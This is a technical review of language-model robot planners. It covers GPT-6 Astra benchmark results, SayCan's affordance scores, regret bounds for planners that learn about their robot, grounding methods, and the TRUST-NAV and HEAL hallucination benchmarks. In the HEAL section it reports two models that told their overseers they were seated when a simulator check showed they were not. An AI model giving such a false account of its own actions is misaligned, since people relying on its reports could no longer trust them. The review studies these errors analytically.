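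Jedlicki, Sethi and Yang (2026), in *Can a Frontier VLM Serve as a Robot Policy for Memory-Dependent Manipulation?*, ran two models in this mode. GPT-4o, from 2024, succeeded in 30.8% of episodes and GPT-6 Astra in 77.8%. Some of Astra's failures came from the information it received. The benchmark's prompt wrongly stated that the gripper reopens after pressing a button, so Astra kept pressing. When the team corrected the prompt and supplied more frequent images on five other tasks, Astra's success rate rose to 92.3%, while GPT-4o's barely changed. Human players scored 90.5% in the same mode without these corrections. The second premise is therefore much stronger for current models than for those behind most published stacks, such as the Qwen planner that did poorly in MiniGrid.

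A language model may be able to list the steps of a task without being able to divide them between two arms. *Profiling a Frontier Agent with EBench* (Yao, Zou and colleagues, 2026) tested Astra on a simulated two-armed robot. On a task with a picture frame, Astra succeeded in one of 20 episodes without an example. It succeeded in 13 when given a written description of a single demonstration, which included what each arm should do. On a task with a gear, the same kind of description improved where Astra put the gear, but it succeeded in three of 20 episodes with or without the description.

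### Speed and physics

The third premise is that language models are slow and know little about dynamics. Researchers can test these two claims separately in simulation by pausing the physics while the model computes. Any remaining failures are then not due to slow answers.

Astra is slow when it controls a robot directly. *Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control* (2026) reports that it averaged 7.8 minutes per episode on one benchmark and 28.4 on another, about nine times and more than ten times as long as a family of trained policies took. Attempts on real robots lasted up to about 20 minutes. The robot maker Galbot had Astra generate walking motions for a simulated humanoid, half a second at a time, with 1,625 numbers in each answer. *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (Galbot Team, 2026) reports an average of 39.9 seconds per call.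 A real robot would have fallen over long before the second answer, and the 250 calls for 30 seconds of movement took nearly three hours.

Even with the physics paused, Astra could not walk the robot to its goal in any of five attempts. A trained motion generator reached it in 13 seconds. In another, more informative test by the Galbot team, a robot hand had to keep turning an object at a set speed. Astra and a policy trained by reinforcement learning started from the same grasps. With a rectangular block, neither dropped it, but the trained policy kept it at the target angle for 63.5% of the time and Astra for 4.4%. With a cylinder, the figures were 76.9% and 0.5%.

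Turning an object in the hand requires some fingers to let go and move while the others carry the weight. Astra could hold the object but rarely managed to turn it. The comparison isn't perfectly even, because the trained policy chose a new action 20 times per simulated second, while Astra could choose up to five actions at once. Four of the block's five starting positions also overlapped with those the policy had trained on, but these differences seem too small to explain such large gaps.

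### Whether better models need fewer learned layers

Astra often does well at grasping and moving objects with a simple gripper, without a trained policy. *An Unexpected Robot Policy* (2026) cites an earlier example of direct control, from 2024, in which GPT-4 generated paths for a robot arm but needed separate models to locate the objects. The most serious objection to the stack is that a trained layer may become unnecessary for much of what robot arms now do if general models keep improving.

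Jedlicki and colleagues provide the best evidence that a language model can control a robot without a separate trained controller. In their main test, Astra received images of the whole episode so far and chose every gripper position. It succeeded in 737 of 800 RoboMME episodes (92.1%). Another team had used Astra as the planner above a policy trained on RoboMME and reached 79.1%. The two systems also differ in other ways, so the trained policy may not be the reason for the lower score. Jedlicki and colleagues also adjusted their prompt after running the test episodes. In an earlier run, Astra had failed all 50 episodes of one task because the camera faced the robot and Astra confused left with right.

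No learned controller remained in their system. The benchmark's motion planner, an ordinary program, moved the arm to each position. The simulator paused for an average of 18.3 seconds to wait for each answer, but real objects would keep moving during that time. Even with these pauses, Astra succeeded in only 54% of episodes on a task where it had to press a button just as a moving cube reached its target. In 12 of the 23 failures, the fingers touched the button while Astra was only trying to get close to it, and in the other 11, Astra pressed it too late.

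In HomeBody, Huh and colleagues at Stanford and Caltech remove one learned layer from a humanoid by letting Astra directly call a library of skills for walking to a place, picking up and placing objects, and opening drawers. Astra first chooses where the robot goes as it explores the kitchen, then builds a 3D model of the room that helps it keep track of things out of view. In one filmed task, a person asks for medicine without saying where it is. The robot finds the right drawer in its stored images, opens it, hands over the medicine and throws away a spoiled carton.

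The team trained no new policy for this, but Astra does not produce the movements inside the skills. To open a drawer, the robot hooks the handle and walks backward. A fast controller has to keep it balanced as the drawer gives way, and such controllers are usually trained with reinforcement learning. HomeBody therefore challenges the need for a vision-language-action model in the middle of the stack, but not the need for trained control at the bottom. The two filmed tasks on the project page show that the system can work, but not how often.

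*Modern LLMs as robot control policies* (Toropov, 2026) describes a trial by Toloka, a company that sells training data for AI, on a two-armed robot. There were two tests, each with 20 fixed scenes. In the harder one, the robot had to pick up a named object from among three and put it in the correct one of two containers. Astra succeeded in 90% of scenes when it controlled the movement from camera images. A conventional program that Astra had written, with separate steps for detecting objects and planning paths, succeeded in 30%. The trial was small and run by a vendor, and with only 20 scenes, the true success rate behind the 90% result could plausibly be anywhere from 70% to 97%.

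When Toloka also had Astra choose from a fixed set of movements based on text descriptions, it succeeded in only 25% of scenes on the easier test, which had one object and one container. This suggests that limiting a good model to text descriptions and fixed movements can waste much of its ability. In every version, the robot's existing controller converted target positions or speeds for the gripper into joint motion. Conventional engineering can usually do this for an arm without any training. Direct control cost about $5 per episode, and Toloka had to adjust the setup to allow for the model's delay.

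### When a trained policy still helps

Yao et al. and the Galbot team each tested Astra with and without a trained policy. In all the tests below, the policy was a version of π0.5. In the combined systems, Astra could either let the policy act or command the robot itself. The RoboDojo figure for the policy alone comes from published results, which the Galbot team reweighted to match its choice of tasks.

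| Benchmark | Trials per system | Policy alone | Astra alone | Astra with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EBench (Yao and colleagues) | 510 | 41.4% | 46.7% | 53.0% |
| RoboDojo, ten tasks (Galbot team) | 50 | 15.7% | 26% | 48% |
| RoboLab, ten tasks (Galbot team) | 50 | 36% | 98% | 92% |
| RoboCasa, 15 tasks (Galbot team) | 75 | 22.7% | 33.3% | 38.7% |
| RoboCasa, only the unseen combinations of skills | 25 | 4% | 56% | 36% |

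The policy helped most when its training had covered the task. For RoboDojo, the Galbot team used a version trained on the benchmark's own tasks, which include folding clothes and building towers with two arms. RoboLab mostly involves picking and placing with one arm, and the policy had no such training for it. Reviewing the policy's poor suggestions there may have made Astra fail a few more times. Similarly, in RoboCasa, the combined system beat Astra alone by 52% to 28% on single skills that the policy had been trained on, but did worse than Astra alone on combinations that were not in the policy's training.

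When the combination worked, the policy produced most of the motion. In RoboDojo, 86% of the executed steps followed the policy's proposals, and Astra intervened mainly to correct a target or a grasp. On EBench, calling a policy also cut the tokens Astra used per success by more than half. *VICTR* (2026) reached a similar view of the division of labour after a small pilot, which found that Astra was a capable planner and that physical execution was the bottleneck.

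On EBench, Astra alone did better than all eight trained policies on short tasks (73.2%), but on long tasks it succeeded in only 27.3% of episodes, while the best trained policy reached 47.6%. A simple version of the argument would predict that a language model does best on long tasks, because they need a good plan. But long tasks also give a clumsy controller more chances to spoil the plan, and Astra's main problem was an accumulation of small accidents. A typical command ran for 1.6 seconds before Astra received another image. In a task with detergent bottles, it knocked over or dropped a bottle in 19 of 20 episodes, then spent much of its remaining time picking bottles up again.

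Combining the two models caused new failures. Yao and colleagues found that Astra often called the policy for tasks at which the policy rarely succeeded. The policy also kept following the original instruction because the interface had no way to pass it a subgoal. When Astra took back control, it often failed to maintain the policy's grip, and the robot dropped objects more often. In the Galbot team's RoboCasa trials, π0.5 set up a mug at a coffee machine in three of five attempts on its own and in none of five with Astra supervising it.

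## Grounding: tying a plan to real objects, abilities and rules

Grounding links the terms of a plan to the real objects, abilities, effects and rules they stand for. Without it, a plan that reads well can fail at the first step. For example, a planner may describe how people usually fetch a mug without having any information about whether a particular kitchen has one.

The term "grounding" comes from the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad, who described the symbol grounding problem in 1990. He asked how the symbols in a machine could mean something to the machine itself, and not only to the people who read them. Engineers usually test only whether a word such as "mug" leads a robot to the right object and whether the rest of the plan works for that object. They can leave open whether the robot understands the word. *Grounding Large Language Models in Interactive Environments with Online Reinforcement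 Learning* (Carta, Romac and colleagues, 2023) uses the term "functional grounding" for handling symbols in a way that lets a system predict and control what happens around it. Such grounding is relative to a particular environment, which may be a simulation with its own physics.

For a planner-and-policy stack, it helps to separate five kinds of grounding, because a plan can be sound on four of them and fail on the fifth:

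- Reference ties a word to an object. "The mug" has to pick out one mug on the counter, and it fails if there are two mugs or none.
- Affordance is what this robot can do with the object in its present state. The arm may be able to lift the mug when it is empty but not when it is full.
- Dynamics is what happens next. If the robot tilts a full mug to get it under the tap, the coffee runs out.
- Domain grounding covers the procedures, units and limits of a specialised field. On a hospital ward, a patient may have a daily fluid limit in millilitres, so the robot needs to know how much the mug holds.
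- Norms are about what is permitted. The only clean mug may belong to a colleague who doesn't lend it.

Better language models help with some of these more than others. Textbooks cover fluid limits and spilled coffee, so a stronger model will probably know more about both. But no training text records where the mug is this morning, how worn this gripper's pads are, or whose mug it is. Someone has to supply these facts, and a strong model will reason from whatever it is given, including errors, as GPT-6 Astra did with the faulty prompt in the RoboMME tests.

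### SayCan: usefulness times the chance of success

An early and influential attempt to supply affordances came from Google. Ahn, Brohan and colleagues (2022), in *Do As I Can, Not As I Say*, start from a spilled drink. A language model asked to help may suggest a vacuum cleaner, which is no use if the room has none or the robot can't operate one. Their system, SayCan, therefore doesn't let the language model write freely. It gives the model a menu of skills and computes how probable the model finds each skill's name as the next line of the plan. A second model estimates whether the robot would succeed at that skill from where it is now. SayCan multiplies the two numbers and runs the skill with the highest product:

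score = p(skill is the right next step | instruction, steps so far) × p(skill succeeds | current state)

The second factor is a value function. If the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, with no discounting, a skill's expected return is its probability of success.

Suppose that the mug robot is in the living room with an empty gripper, and someone asks for the mug. With invented numbers, the four skills might score as follows:

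| Skill | Usefulness (language model) | Chance of success (value function) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up the mug | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.025 |
| Go to the counter | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.270 |
| Rinse the mug | 0.15 | 0.02 | 0.003 |
| Put down the mug | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.0005 |

The language model alone would choose "pick up the mug", which is impossible from the living room. The product is higher for "go to the counter". The project page for *Do As I Can, Not As I Say* describes a similar real case. The language model scored "pick up the sponge" higher, but the robot chose "find a sponge" first because picking it up had a low chance of success.

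Now suppose the value function mistakes a vase on the coffee table for the mug and estimates a 0.70 chance of picking it up. The product for "pick up the mug" rises to 0.35, and the robot grasps at the vase, even though the language model's scores haven't changed and the other three value estimates are still correct. Any estimate above 0.54 for this skill would bring the original error back.

The error can also spread to later steps. SayCan adds each chosen skill to the language model's prompt whether or not it worked, so after a failed grasp the model continues as if the robot were holding the mug. Ahn and colleagues acknowledge that the system does not easily react when a skill fails despite a high value. The formula in their appendix also sets the chance of success for "put down" at 1.0, on the assumption that the language model will choose it only after the robot has picked something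 up. Another passage in the appendix says this estimate depends on the state of the gripper. With the fixed value, neither factor would stop the robot from going to the sofa and opening an empty gripper.

Multiplying the two numbers also assumes that a failed skill contributes nothing. That is reasonable for a grasp that misses the mug, but a grasp that knocks it off the counter leaves the robot worse off than before, and the score doesn't distinguish between the two failures.

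### What reinforcement learning did in SayCan

SayCan's main experiments used reinforcement learning mostly to estimate whether skills would succeed, not to perform them, although the paper is often cited as an example of a language model above reinforcement-learning controllers. For "pick up", the arm followed a policy trained by imitation on 68,000 demonstrations that people gave by remote control and 12,000 successful runs by earlier policies. The imitation policies succeeded more often than those trained by reinforcement learning. The value function for "pick up" came from reinforcement learning, mainly in simulation, so it estimated the success of a different policy from the one that moved the arm.

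The team also had to rescale the value function linearly into a probability, with a raw value of 0.2 becoming 0 and 0.5 becoming 1. On that scale, a small error in the raw value is enough to cause the mistake about the vase. A raw value of 0.215 gives the correct estimate of 0.05, and 0.362 is high enough to change the choice.

Conventional programs carried out the other skills. "Put down" was a scripted motion. "Go to" used a path planner and a list of known object locations, so the engineers had supplied much of the reference grounding by hand. The chance of success for "go to" was meant to fall with distance, reaching zero at 100 metres, which would put every place within ten metres at 0.9 or above.

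Ahn and colleagues tested the system on 101 instructions with PaLM, a language model that is weak by current standards. Each plan and each run counted as a success if at least two of three judges approved it. In a mock kitchen where the skills had been trained, 84% of the plans were right and the robot carried out 74% of the instructions. In a real office kitchen, the figures fell to 81% and 60%, so the change of room affected the skills much more than the planning.

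Without the value functions, the share of correct plans in the mock kitchen fell from 84% to 67%, so the failure rate roughly doubled. The claim in the paper's introduction that grounding "nearly doubles the performance" is hard to reconcile with these numbers. The effect was largest on 11 instructions that started from different situations, for example with the robot already holding the can it was supposed to deliver. SayCan planned seven of them correctly and the language model alone planned two. The sample is small, but the value functions were built to handle this kind of case. Ahn and colleagues also attribute 35% of the system's failures to the value functions' wrong estimates of what the robot could do, and the rest to the language model.

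A later test with drawers is a real example of the problem illustrated by the vase. Instead of a trained value function, the team used a rule of thumb that treated every drawer skill as possible whenever the robot was next to the drawer. All 21 plans were correct, but the robot completed only 33% of them because it often failed to open the drawer wide enough or close it fully. Since the rule depended only on the robot's position, the planner had no information that the skill was unreliable.

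### A theory of planners that learn about their robot

SayCan needs its estimates before the robot starts work. A planner might instead learn what its robot can do from a record of past attempts kept in its prompt. *From Words to Actions* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2024) analyses this possibility mathematically for a system with a planner, an actor (the low-level policy) and a reporter, which turns the physical state into text for the planner.

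The planner lacks information about how the world responds to actions and how capable the actor is. He et al. combine these two unknowns in one hidden variable, z. Each value of z is a possible pairing of world and actor, such as a narrow kitchen and a clumsy robot. The result of a subgoal depends on both. "Pick up the mug" may fail because the mug is heavy or because the gripper is weak, and the planner can't distinguish the two causes.

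Suppose that the language model's training data contained expert plans for every possible world, and that it learned them perfectly. He and colleagues prove that it will then behave like a weighted mixture of experts:

π_LLM(g | history) = Σ_z P(z | history) · π*_z(g | history)

Here π*_z is the best planner for world z, and P(z | history) is the probability of that world given the prompt. As evidence accumulates, the mixture should approach the best planner for the actual world. Real language models learned mostly from text by people who had never seen the robot, so the assumption is optimistic. The result is still useful because it shows what can go wrong even in this ideal case.

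He and colleagues measure performance by regret, the total reward the planner loses over T episodes compared with the best planner for the true world. If regret grows more slowly than T, the average loss per episode shrinks towards zero, which means the planner is learning. If regret grows in proportion to T, the planner keeps losing about the same amount of reward per episode.

Their example of the second case needs only two subgoals, which for the mug robot could be returning by the hall or through a narrow gap beside the table. The hall always works but is slow, so it earns 0.5. The gap earns 1 if the robot gets through and 0 if it gets stuck. The planner assigns equal probability to N possible worlds. In one of them the robot always gets through the gap, and in all the others it gets stuck more than half the time, so the hall is better in those worlds. The language model therefore suggests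 the hall with probability 1 − 1/N.

A trip through the hall reveals nothing about the gap. Afterwards all N worlds are still equally likely, and the next suggestion is no better informed than the last. If the robot is in fact in the favourable world, it loses 0.5 on every such trip. The chance that it takes the hall on all T trips is (1 − 1/N)^T, so its expected regret is at least

0.5 · T · (1 − 1/N)^T

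With 100 worlds and 100 trips, this bound is about 18, and if N and T grow together it stays near 0.18 T, so regret is linear. This result requires the number of possible worlds to grow with the number of trips. With 10 worlds and 100 trips, the bound is only about 0.001, because the planner will almost certainly have suggested the gap at some point. So a planner that always follows the language model's suggestions can get stuck in this way, but it won't always.

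The repair is occasional exploration. In a small share ε of episodes, the planner ignores the language model and follows a separate rule that tries out subgoals in order to learn about the world. (The paper's pseudocode has these two branches the wrong way round, but the text and the proof agree on this version.) The rule has to be informative enough that any two possible worlds would produce noticeably different results under it. Apart from minor terms, the regret is then at most

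A/ε + H · T · ε

where H is the number of steps in an episode and A depends mainly on H, the number of worlds and how informative the exploration is. The first term is the loss from still not knowing the true world, which falls with more exploration. The second is the loss from the exploratory episodes themselves. The best compromise makes ε shrink in proportion to 1/√T, and the total regret then grows roughly as √T.

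If ε is 1/√T, for instance, a robot explores in 10 of its first 100 episodes, or in 100 of 10,000. The share of exploratory episodes falls, but their number keeps rising. This exploration is acceptable when the worst outcome is a robot stuck beside a table. In the theory, each step earns a reward between 0 and 1, so an episode can never lose more than H, and a robot that scalds someone loses no more than one that delivers nothing. A regret of √T therefore puts no useful limit on injuries. If the gap might hide a child on the floor, the robot should get the information it needs from a camera, a simulation or a person instead of trying the gap.

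Exploration also doesn't correct errors in the models themselves. When He and colleagues allow for an imperfect language model and an imperfect reporter, their bound gains a term of the form H² · T · Δ, where Δ measures how far the two are from perfect. For given models Δ is roughly fixed, so the term grows in proportion to T however much the robot explores. The bound is only an upper limit, so real losses may grow more slowly. But if the reporter regularly describes the vase as a mug, for example, the bound no longer guarantees improvement.

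### Other ways to supply grounding

SayCan uses value functions outside the language model to ground its plans. Engineers have also trained language models on feedback from the environment, or given them maps, written procedures or explicit rules. No single method provides all five kinds of grounding.

| Method | Kinds it supplies | Kinds it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Value functions for skills | Affordance, and reference in part | Dynamics beyond the current skill, domain, norms |
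| Training on environment feedback | Affordance and dynamics of the training environment | Reference, if the state report is wrong; domain and norms, unless the training data or reward reflects them |
| Maps and scene models | Reference | Affordance, dynamics, domain, norms |
| Retrieved procedures | Domain, and norms that someone has written down | Reference, affordance, and the dynamics of this robot |
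| Explicit domain models | Affordance, dynamics, domain and norms, as far as engineers write rules for them | Reference |

#### Training on environment feedback

Carta and colleagues give three reasons why a language model's knowledge may not fit an environment. Training to predict the next word doesn't reward solving problems there, the model cannot intervene to discover causes, and it doesn't learn from the results of its own actions. Their method, GLAM, addresses all three by letting the model act and learn in a text version of BabyAI, a grid world with objects to find and move.

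At each step the prompt contains the goal, a description of what the agent can see, and six possible commands, such as "turn left" and "pick up". GLAM computes the probability of each command by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens, then samples one command according to these probabilities. The agent receives a reward only when it reaches the goal. PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, then adjusts the language model's weights. The method takes a lot of computation because the model must evaluate every command separately at every step. The team spread this work over several copies of a small model with 780 million parameters.

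The model learns how the training world behaves this way. If "pick up" never works from two squares away, the model can learn that without anyone writing it down. It doesn't learn to connect words to objects it perceives, because the text version deliberately removes the problem of perception. A robot with a camera might receive a wrong description, and GLAM's training doesn't prepare the model for that.

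GLIDER shows that a model can learn much of this from recordings, without acting in the environment during the main part of its training. Hu and colleagues first trained their model to imitate recorded runs in text worlds, then improved it with reinforcement learning on the same kind of data. After this training, Llama-3-8B scored 68.3 out of 100 on unseen science tasks, compared with 22.7 when it was only prompted to alternate reasoning and acting.

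The choice of recordings made a large difference. The reinforcement-learning stage scored 29.7 with expert runs only and 36.0 with mediocre runs only. A mix of one part expert runs to two parts mediocre ones gave the best result. Hu and colleagues suggest that the expert runs were too similar to each other and covered too few situations. In He and colleagues' terms, the mediocre runs contain exploration that somebody else has already done. This matters where errors are dangerous, because a robot can learn from a recorded accident without causing another.

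A new environment may still require more training, in which case GLIDER freezes the lower level and retrains only the planner through live interaction. Hu and colleagues tested this on three tasks left out of the original training, including boiling a substance, and GLIDER learned faster than two standard methods. But both of GLIDER's levels write text commands, and the frozen lower level never had to handle a new gripper or a wet mug, so the result is little evidence of how well a stack would transfer to a different robot.

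#### Maps and scene models

A semantic map records which objects are in which rooms, and often where in the room they are. Early versions added labels from an object detector to the floor plan that a robot builds as it drives around. More recent ones are scene graphs, in which a language model can look up relations such as "mug on counter". HomeBody's reconstructed 3D kitchen serves the same purpose.

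Maps are the most direct way to tie a word to an object. A program can look up "mug" in the map and find one entry, several or none. The entry doesn't show whether the arm can lift the mug or whether its owner would mind it doing so, unless somebody adds this by hand. Maps also go out of date when people move things. Sobczak, Keleşoğlu and Nowak (2026), in *Risk-Aware Semantic Grounding for Trustworthy LLM-Based Robot Planning*, criticise earlier mapping systems for relying on the map once it is built and never checking whether a new instruction is consistent with it.

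#### Retrieved procedures

Specialised knowledge is often written down, for example in a ward protocol or a coffee machine's manual. In retrieval, a search program finds the passages relevant to a request and adds them to the planner's prompt. The planner then doesn't have to rely on what it learned in training, and a hospital can change a rule by editing a document.

On the ward, the mug robot might retrieve the rule that a patient may drink at most 1,000 millilitres a day. To follow it, the robot also needs to know how much the patient has already drunk that day and how full the mug is, neither of which is in the protocol. The planner could also misread or ignore the rule, because text in a prompt influences a plan but doesn't guarantee that the plan will comply.

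#### Explicit domain models

Rules in a formal language are stricter than SayCan's scores. The most common such language is PDDL (Planning Domain Definition Language), in which an engineer lists each action's preconditions and effects. For "pick up the mug", the preconditions might be that the gripper is empty and the robot is at the counter, and the effect that the gripper holds the mug. Preconditions specify when an action can start, as the starting states do in an option. A language-model planner otherwise has no such specification. An action is ruled out completely if its preconditions are not met, whereas SayCan can still choose an unlikely skill if all the others score worse.

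*Constrained Natural Language Action Planning for Resilient Embodied Systems* (Byrd, Rivera and colleagues, 2025) combines such rules with a language model. A conventional planning program handles the parts of a task that the rules cover, and the language model handles the rest. The system formally checks the language model's output against the same rules. It solved 99% of the household tasks in ALFWorld, a text benchmark. ALFWorld's actions, such as "heat" and "clean", are easy to write rules for because each has one definite effect.

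On ten tasks with a real four-legged robot, the combination of a language model and a conventional planner succeeded 100% of the time, the language model alone 50%, and the conventional planner alone 30%. Ten tasks are too few to estimate success rates reliably, but the conventional planner's low score is consistent with a known weakness of domain models. Their rules must be written in advance, and nobody can anticipate everything that may come up in an open environment.

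Domain models need facts as well as rules. The precondition "gripper is empty" is useful only if a sensor correctly detects whether it is. An action's listed effects describe what should happen, so a plan can satisfy every rule and still fail because the mug slips out of the gripper.

### TRUST-NAV: scoring three kinds of bad instruction

TRUST-NAV, a benchmark published by Sobczak and colleagues in September 2026, tests whether a planner detects that an instruction doesn't fit its map. It has 206 instructions for a robot in one simulated flat. Of these, 95 are valid and 41 are ambiguous, such as "go to the chair" in a home with several chairs, where the robot should ask which one. Another 40 name an object that isn't in the flat, such as a piano, and 30 name an object that is in the flat but not in the place given, such as a refrigerator in the bedroom. The robot should reject both of these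 kinds.

The team also built a system that assesses each instruction before any planning starts. A language model reads the instruction and a summary of the map, and gives three scores between 0 and 1: ambiguity (a), hallucination (h) and semantic conflict (c). Fixed rules then decide. The system rejects the instruction if h is above 0.80 or c is above 0.85, and asks for clarification if a is above 0.40. In all other cases it computes a combined risk

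R = 0.3a + 0.4h + 0.3c

and goes ahead if R is at most 0.30, asks if it is at most 0.70, and otherwise rejects.

The separate limits exist because an average can hide a serious problem. If h is 0.9 and the other two are zero, R is 0.36, and going by R alone, the robot would ask a question about a piano that doesn't exist. But the published limits still miss cases just below them. If h is 0.7 and the other two are zero, R is 0.28 and the instruction goes straight to the planner, even though the language model's score means the object is probably absent. The planner can still decline the instruction.

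The comparison included two language-model planners without this first stage and a simple program that goes to the nearest object whose name it recognises. All the language-model systems used GPT-5.4-mini. The first four columns show how often each system made the right choice between going ahead, asking and rejecting, and the last shows how often it got a plan with several stops exactly right.

| System | Ambiguous | No such object | Wrong place | All instructions | Exact multi-stop plans |
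|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest-object program | 0% | 82.5% | 13.3% | 46.6% | 0% |
| Language model with a list of objects | 78.0% | 67.5% | 86.7% | 85.0% | 80.3% |
| Language model with map-lookup tools | 58.5% | 92.5% | 86.7% | 82.0% | 65.6% |
| Risk scores first, then lookup tools | 87.8% | 82.5% | 96.7% | 84.0% | 42.6% |

The risk scores helped with ambiguity and conflict, though they beat the next best system by only four instructions in one case and three in the other. They didn't help with missing objects. The planner that could look things up in the map did best in those cases, and the risk scores did no better than a program without a language model that stops when it finds no matching word. A lookup can determine whether a piano is on the map, and asking a language model to estimate the answer seems to add errors.

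Planning was also much worse with the risk scores. Caution, the explanation Sobczak and colleagues give, accounts for only about half of this. Of the 61 valid instructions with several stops, the system wrongly questioned or rejected 17, and it got the plans wrong for 18 of the 44 it accepted. The planner with the same tools but no risk scores questioned or rejected 13 and got 8 wrong. The paper doesn't explain why a check that runs before planning would make the later plans worse.

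All three scores concern reference, meaning whether a phrase fits several objects, none, or one in a different place. They don't measure safety, so a request to take a mug of boiling water to a toddler could score zero on all three if the map contained exactly one such mug and the request named the right room. The benchmark also doesn't cover perception errors, because the test flat never changes and the robot's map of it is always correct.

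## Hallucinated plans and other planning errors

If someone asks a robot to start the washing machine in a home without one, the planner should decline or ask what the person meant. Many planners write a plan for the missing machine instead. Researchers call this a hallucinated plan, but some also use the term for lucky guesses, unsafe plans and steps that cannot start. The differences matter because a program that looks for missing objects won't detect that a robot is about to chop salad on a board covered in chicken juice.

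### Telling planning errors apart

Chakraborty, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *HEAL*, give a definition that a program can apply. They compare the planner's output y with a scene description x, which lists the objects present and the states each can take:

H(x, y) = 1 if y mentions an object or state that x does not support, and 0 otherwise

A plan fails this test if it sends the mug to a dishwasher that the kitchen lacks. It also fails if it asks for an impossible state, as when one model's plan called for a chair to be "ARRANGED" and the simulator allowed only states such as clean or occupied. The test doesn't check the current state of objects, so a plan that treats a clean mug as dirty still passes, because a mug can be dirty.

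Other planning errors need other tests:

| Error | How to recognise it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated plan | It refers to an object, state or ability that the situation does not contain | "Put the mug in the dishwasher" in a kitchen without one |
| Inapplicable step | Everything exists, but the step cannot start now | "Pick up the mug" while the gripper holds a plate |
| Latent failure | Every step runs, and the harm shows later | The robot dries the mug with a cloth that has touched raw chicken |
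| Irreversible failure | No later step can repair the damage | The robot rinses out a mug that held someone's dissolved medicine |
| Unsafe but feasible plan | It reaches the goal but puts someone at risk | The robot carries boiling water over a crawling baby |
| Sound plan, badly executed | The steps were right, but the low-level policy failed | The mug slips out of the gripper |

The categories overlap. *SIMMER* (Lu, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) treats irreversible failures as a subset of latent ones, but a failure can be both irreversible and immediately obvious, as when a robot drops a mug and breaks it. The channel between planner and policy can also turn one error into another. If the planner hallucinates a dishwasher and a program looks it up in a list of objects, the lookup fails and the step stops there. A policy that accepts any sentence may instead open the nearest cupboard and put the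 mug in it.

Some planning errors are hard to classify. When the task was to turn on a washing machine and the scene contained only a bathroom and a shower, one model that Chakraborty and colleagues tested turned on the shower. The plan contains no hallucination by their test, because the shower exists and can be on, and no step is blocked. The error is best described as a latent failure caused by a bad substitution, since every step appears to succeed but the clothes stay dirty. In another case, a model correctly stated that there was no cat to pick up, then decided to pick up a pair of trousers.

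*VagueBench* (2026) describes an agent that washed a cabbage properly when the instruction mentioned the sink, but chose the faucet as its target when it did not. The benchmark counts this substitution as an error, though the person might not mind. *Are Frontier VLM Agents Ready to Be Robot Generalists?* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar substitution that did more damage. A DeepSeek model cleaned a bar of soap and put it in "Bathtub" instead of "BathtubBasin", a separate object in the simulator, and met only one of three goal conditions. In the same study, two models approached a couch, issued the command to sit, reported that they were seated and stopped. The simulator's check found that neither was sitting. "Seated" is a possible state, so the definition in HEAL does not cover this false report.

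The definition can also be too strict. In one task, the robot was told not to bump into a printer, but there was no printer. The model added "do not touch the printer" to its goals, which counts as a hallucination even though the robot cannot break that rule.

### HEAL: requests that do not fit the scene

Chakraborty and colleagues took tasks from two household simulators, VirtualHome and BEHAVIOR, and wrote 2,574 prompts in which the task and the scene disagree. The models had to output the conditions that should hold at the end, such as "soap inside washing machine", and not the individual steps. The team created the mismatch in four ways:

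- They added a missing object to the task, such as a refrigerator in a request to wash clothes.
- They removed an object that the task needs.
- They renamed objects in the scene, so that a washing machine became a "washer".
- They replaced the whole scene, so that the robot had to wash clothes with only a table, a cupboard and a plate.

The table gives the percentage of objects in the output that were not in the scene, for six of the 12 models in VirtualHome.

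| Model | Original prompt | Added object | Removed object | Renamed objects | Replaced scene |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.0 | 0.0 | 2.2 | 3.0 | 6.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2.1 | 2.2 | 16.6 | 31.0 | 14.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.5 | 0.6 | 22.4 | 5.7 | 36.0 |
| GPT-4o | 1.0 | 2.9 | 7.6 | 22.6 | 36.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.5 | 12.8 | 22.8 | 8.0 | 37.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1, distilled into Llama 8B | 19.7 | 48.6 | 37.6 | 40.2 | 57.1 |

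All of these models are now old. Ratios mean little when the baseline is close to zero, so the paper's best-known figure, that the new prompts raise hallucination up to 40 times, is less useful than the spread between models. In BEHAVIOR, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model's hallucination rate rose more than 150-fold, from 0.41% to 63.1%. With the scene replaced, the worst model in the table hallucinated almost ten times as often as the best.

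Most errors with renamed objects are naming slips, such as "bucket" for "pail". They would stop a robot that looks up exact names, but probably not one whose policy can interpret ordinary sentences.

More reasoning did not reliably reduce hallucination. Gemini 2.5 Flash hallucinated 36.0% of its objects in replaced scenes with its reasoning mode on and 18.4% with it off. The written reasoning of two small models shows how this can happen. One wrote that the washing machine was not on the list, then that "it's implied because the task involves loading clothes into it".

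Avoiding hallucination also did not guarantee a good plan. When the scene didn't fit the task, the right output was an empty plan or a refusal. Among outputs without hallucinations, Gemini 2.0 Flash did this 73.7% of the time and Llama 3.3 70B 19.0%. Most of the remaining outputs repurposed objects in the room. When only a single object had been removed, no model declined in more than about 20% of outputs without hallucinations. This result is harder to interpret because a robot without soap might still usefully load the machine.

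The team also told three small models which of the objects they had mentioned were missing, then asked for a new answer. In replaced scenes, the Qwen model mentioned 71% of the missing objects at first and 42% after this correction.

### Planning ahead and acting step by step

HEAL covers what a plan refers to. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miro-Lopez-Feliu, Miró López-Feliu and colleagues, 2026) uses a program to determine whether each step can run and whether the steps reach the goal. It has 50 tasks written in plain language, including stacking blocks, delivering parcels and assigning hospital beds, each with a hidden set of PDDL rules. Ten of the tasks have no solution.

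In one condition, the language model wrote a complete plan or declared the task unsolvable. In the other, it acted one step at a time and could inspect the current state at any time. An inapplicable action ended the attempt, because such an action might be dangerous in a real system. The team tested four models with six prompting methods for planning ahead and three agent designs for acting step by step, for a total of 1,800 episodes.

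The best combination for planning ahead, GPT-4o prompted to reason first, solved 31 of the 40 solvable tasks (77.5%). The best combination for acting step by step, also with GPT-4o, solved 16 (40%). An agent that acts step by step can always write the whole plan first and then carry it out. The researchers prove that this would work at least as well as the planner it copies if the agent has enough calls, as it did here. The drop therefore comes from how the agents behaved, not from a harder environment.

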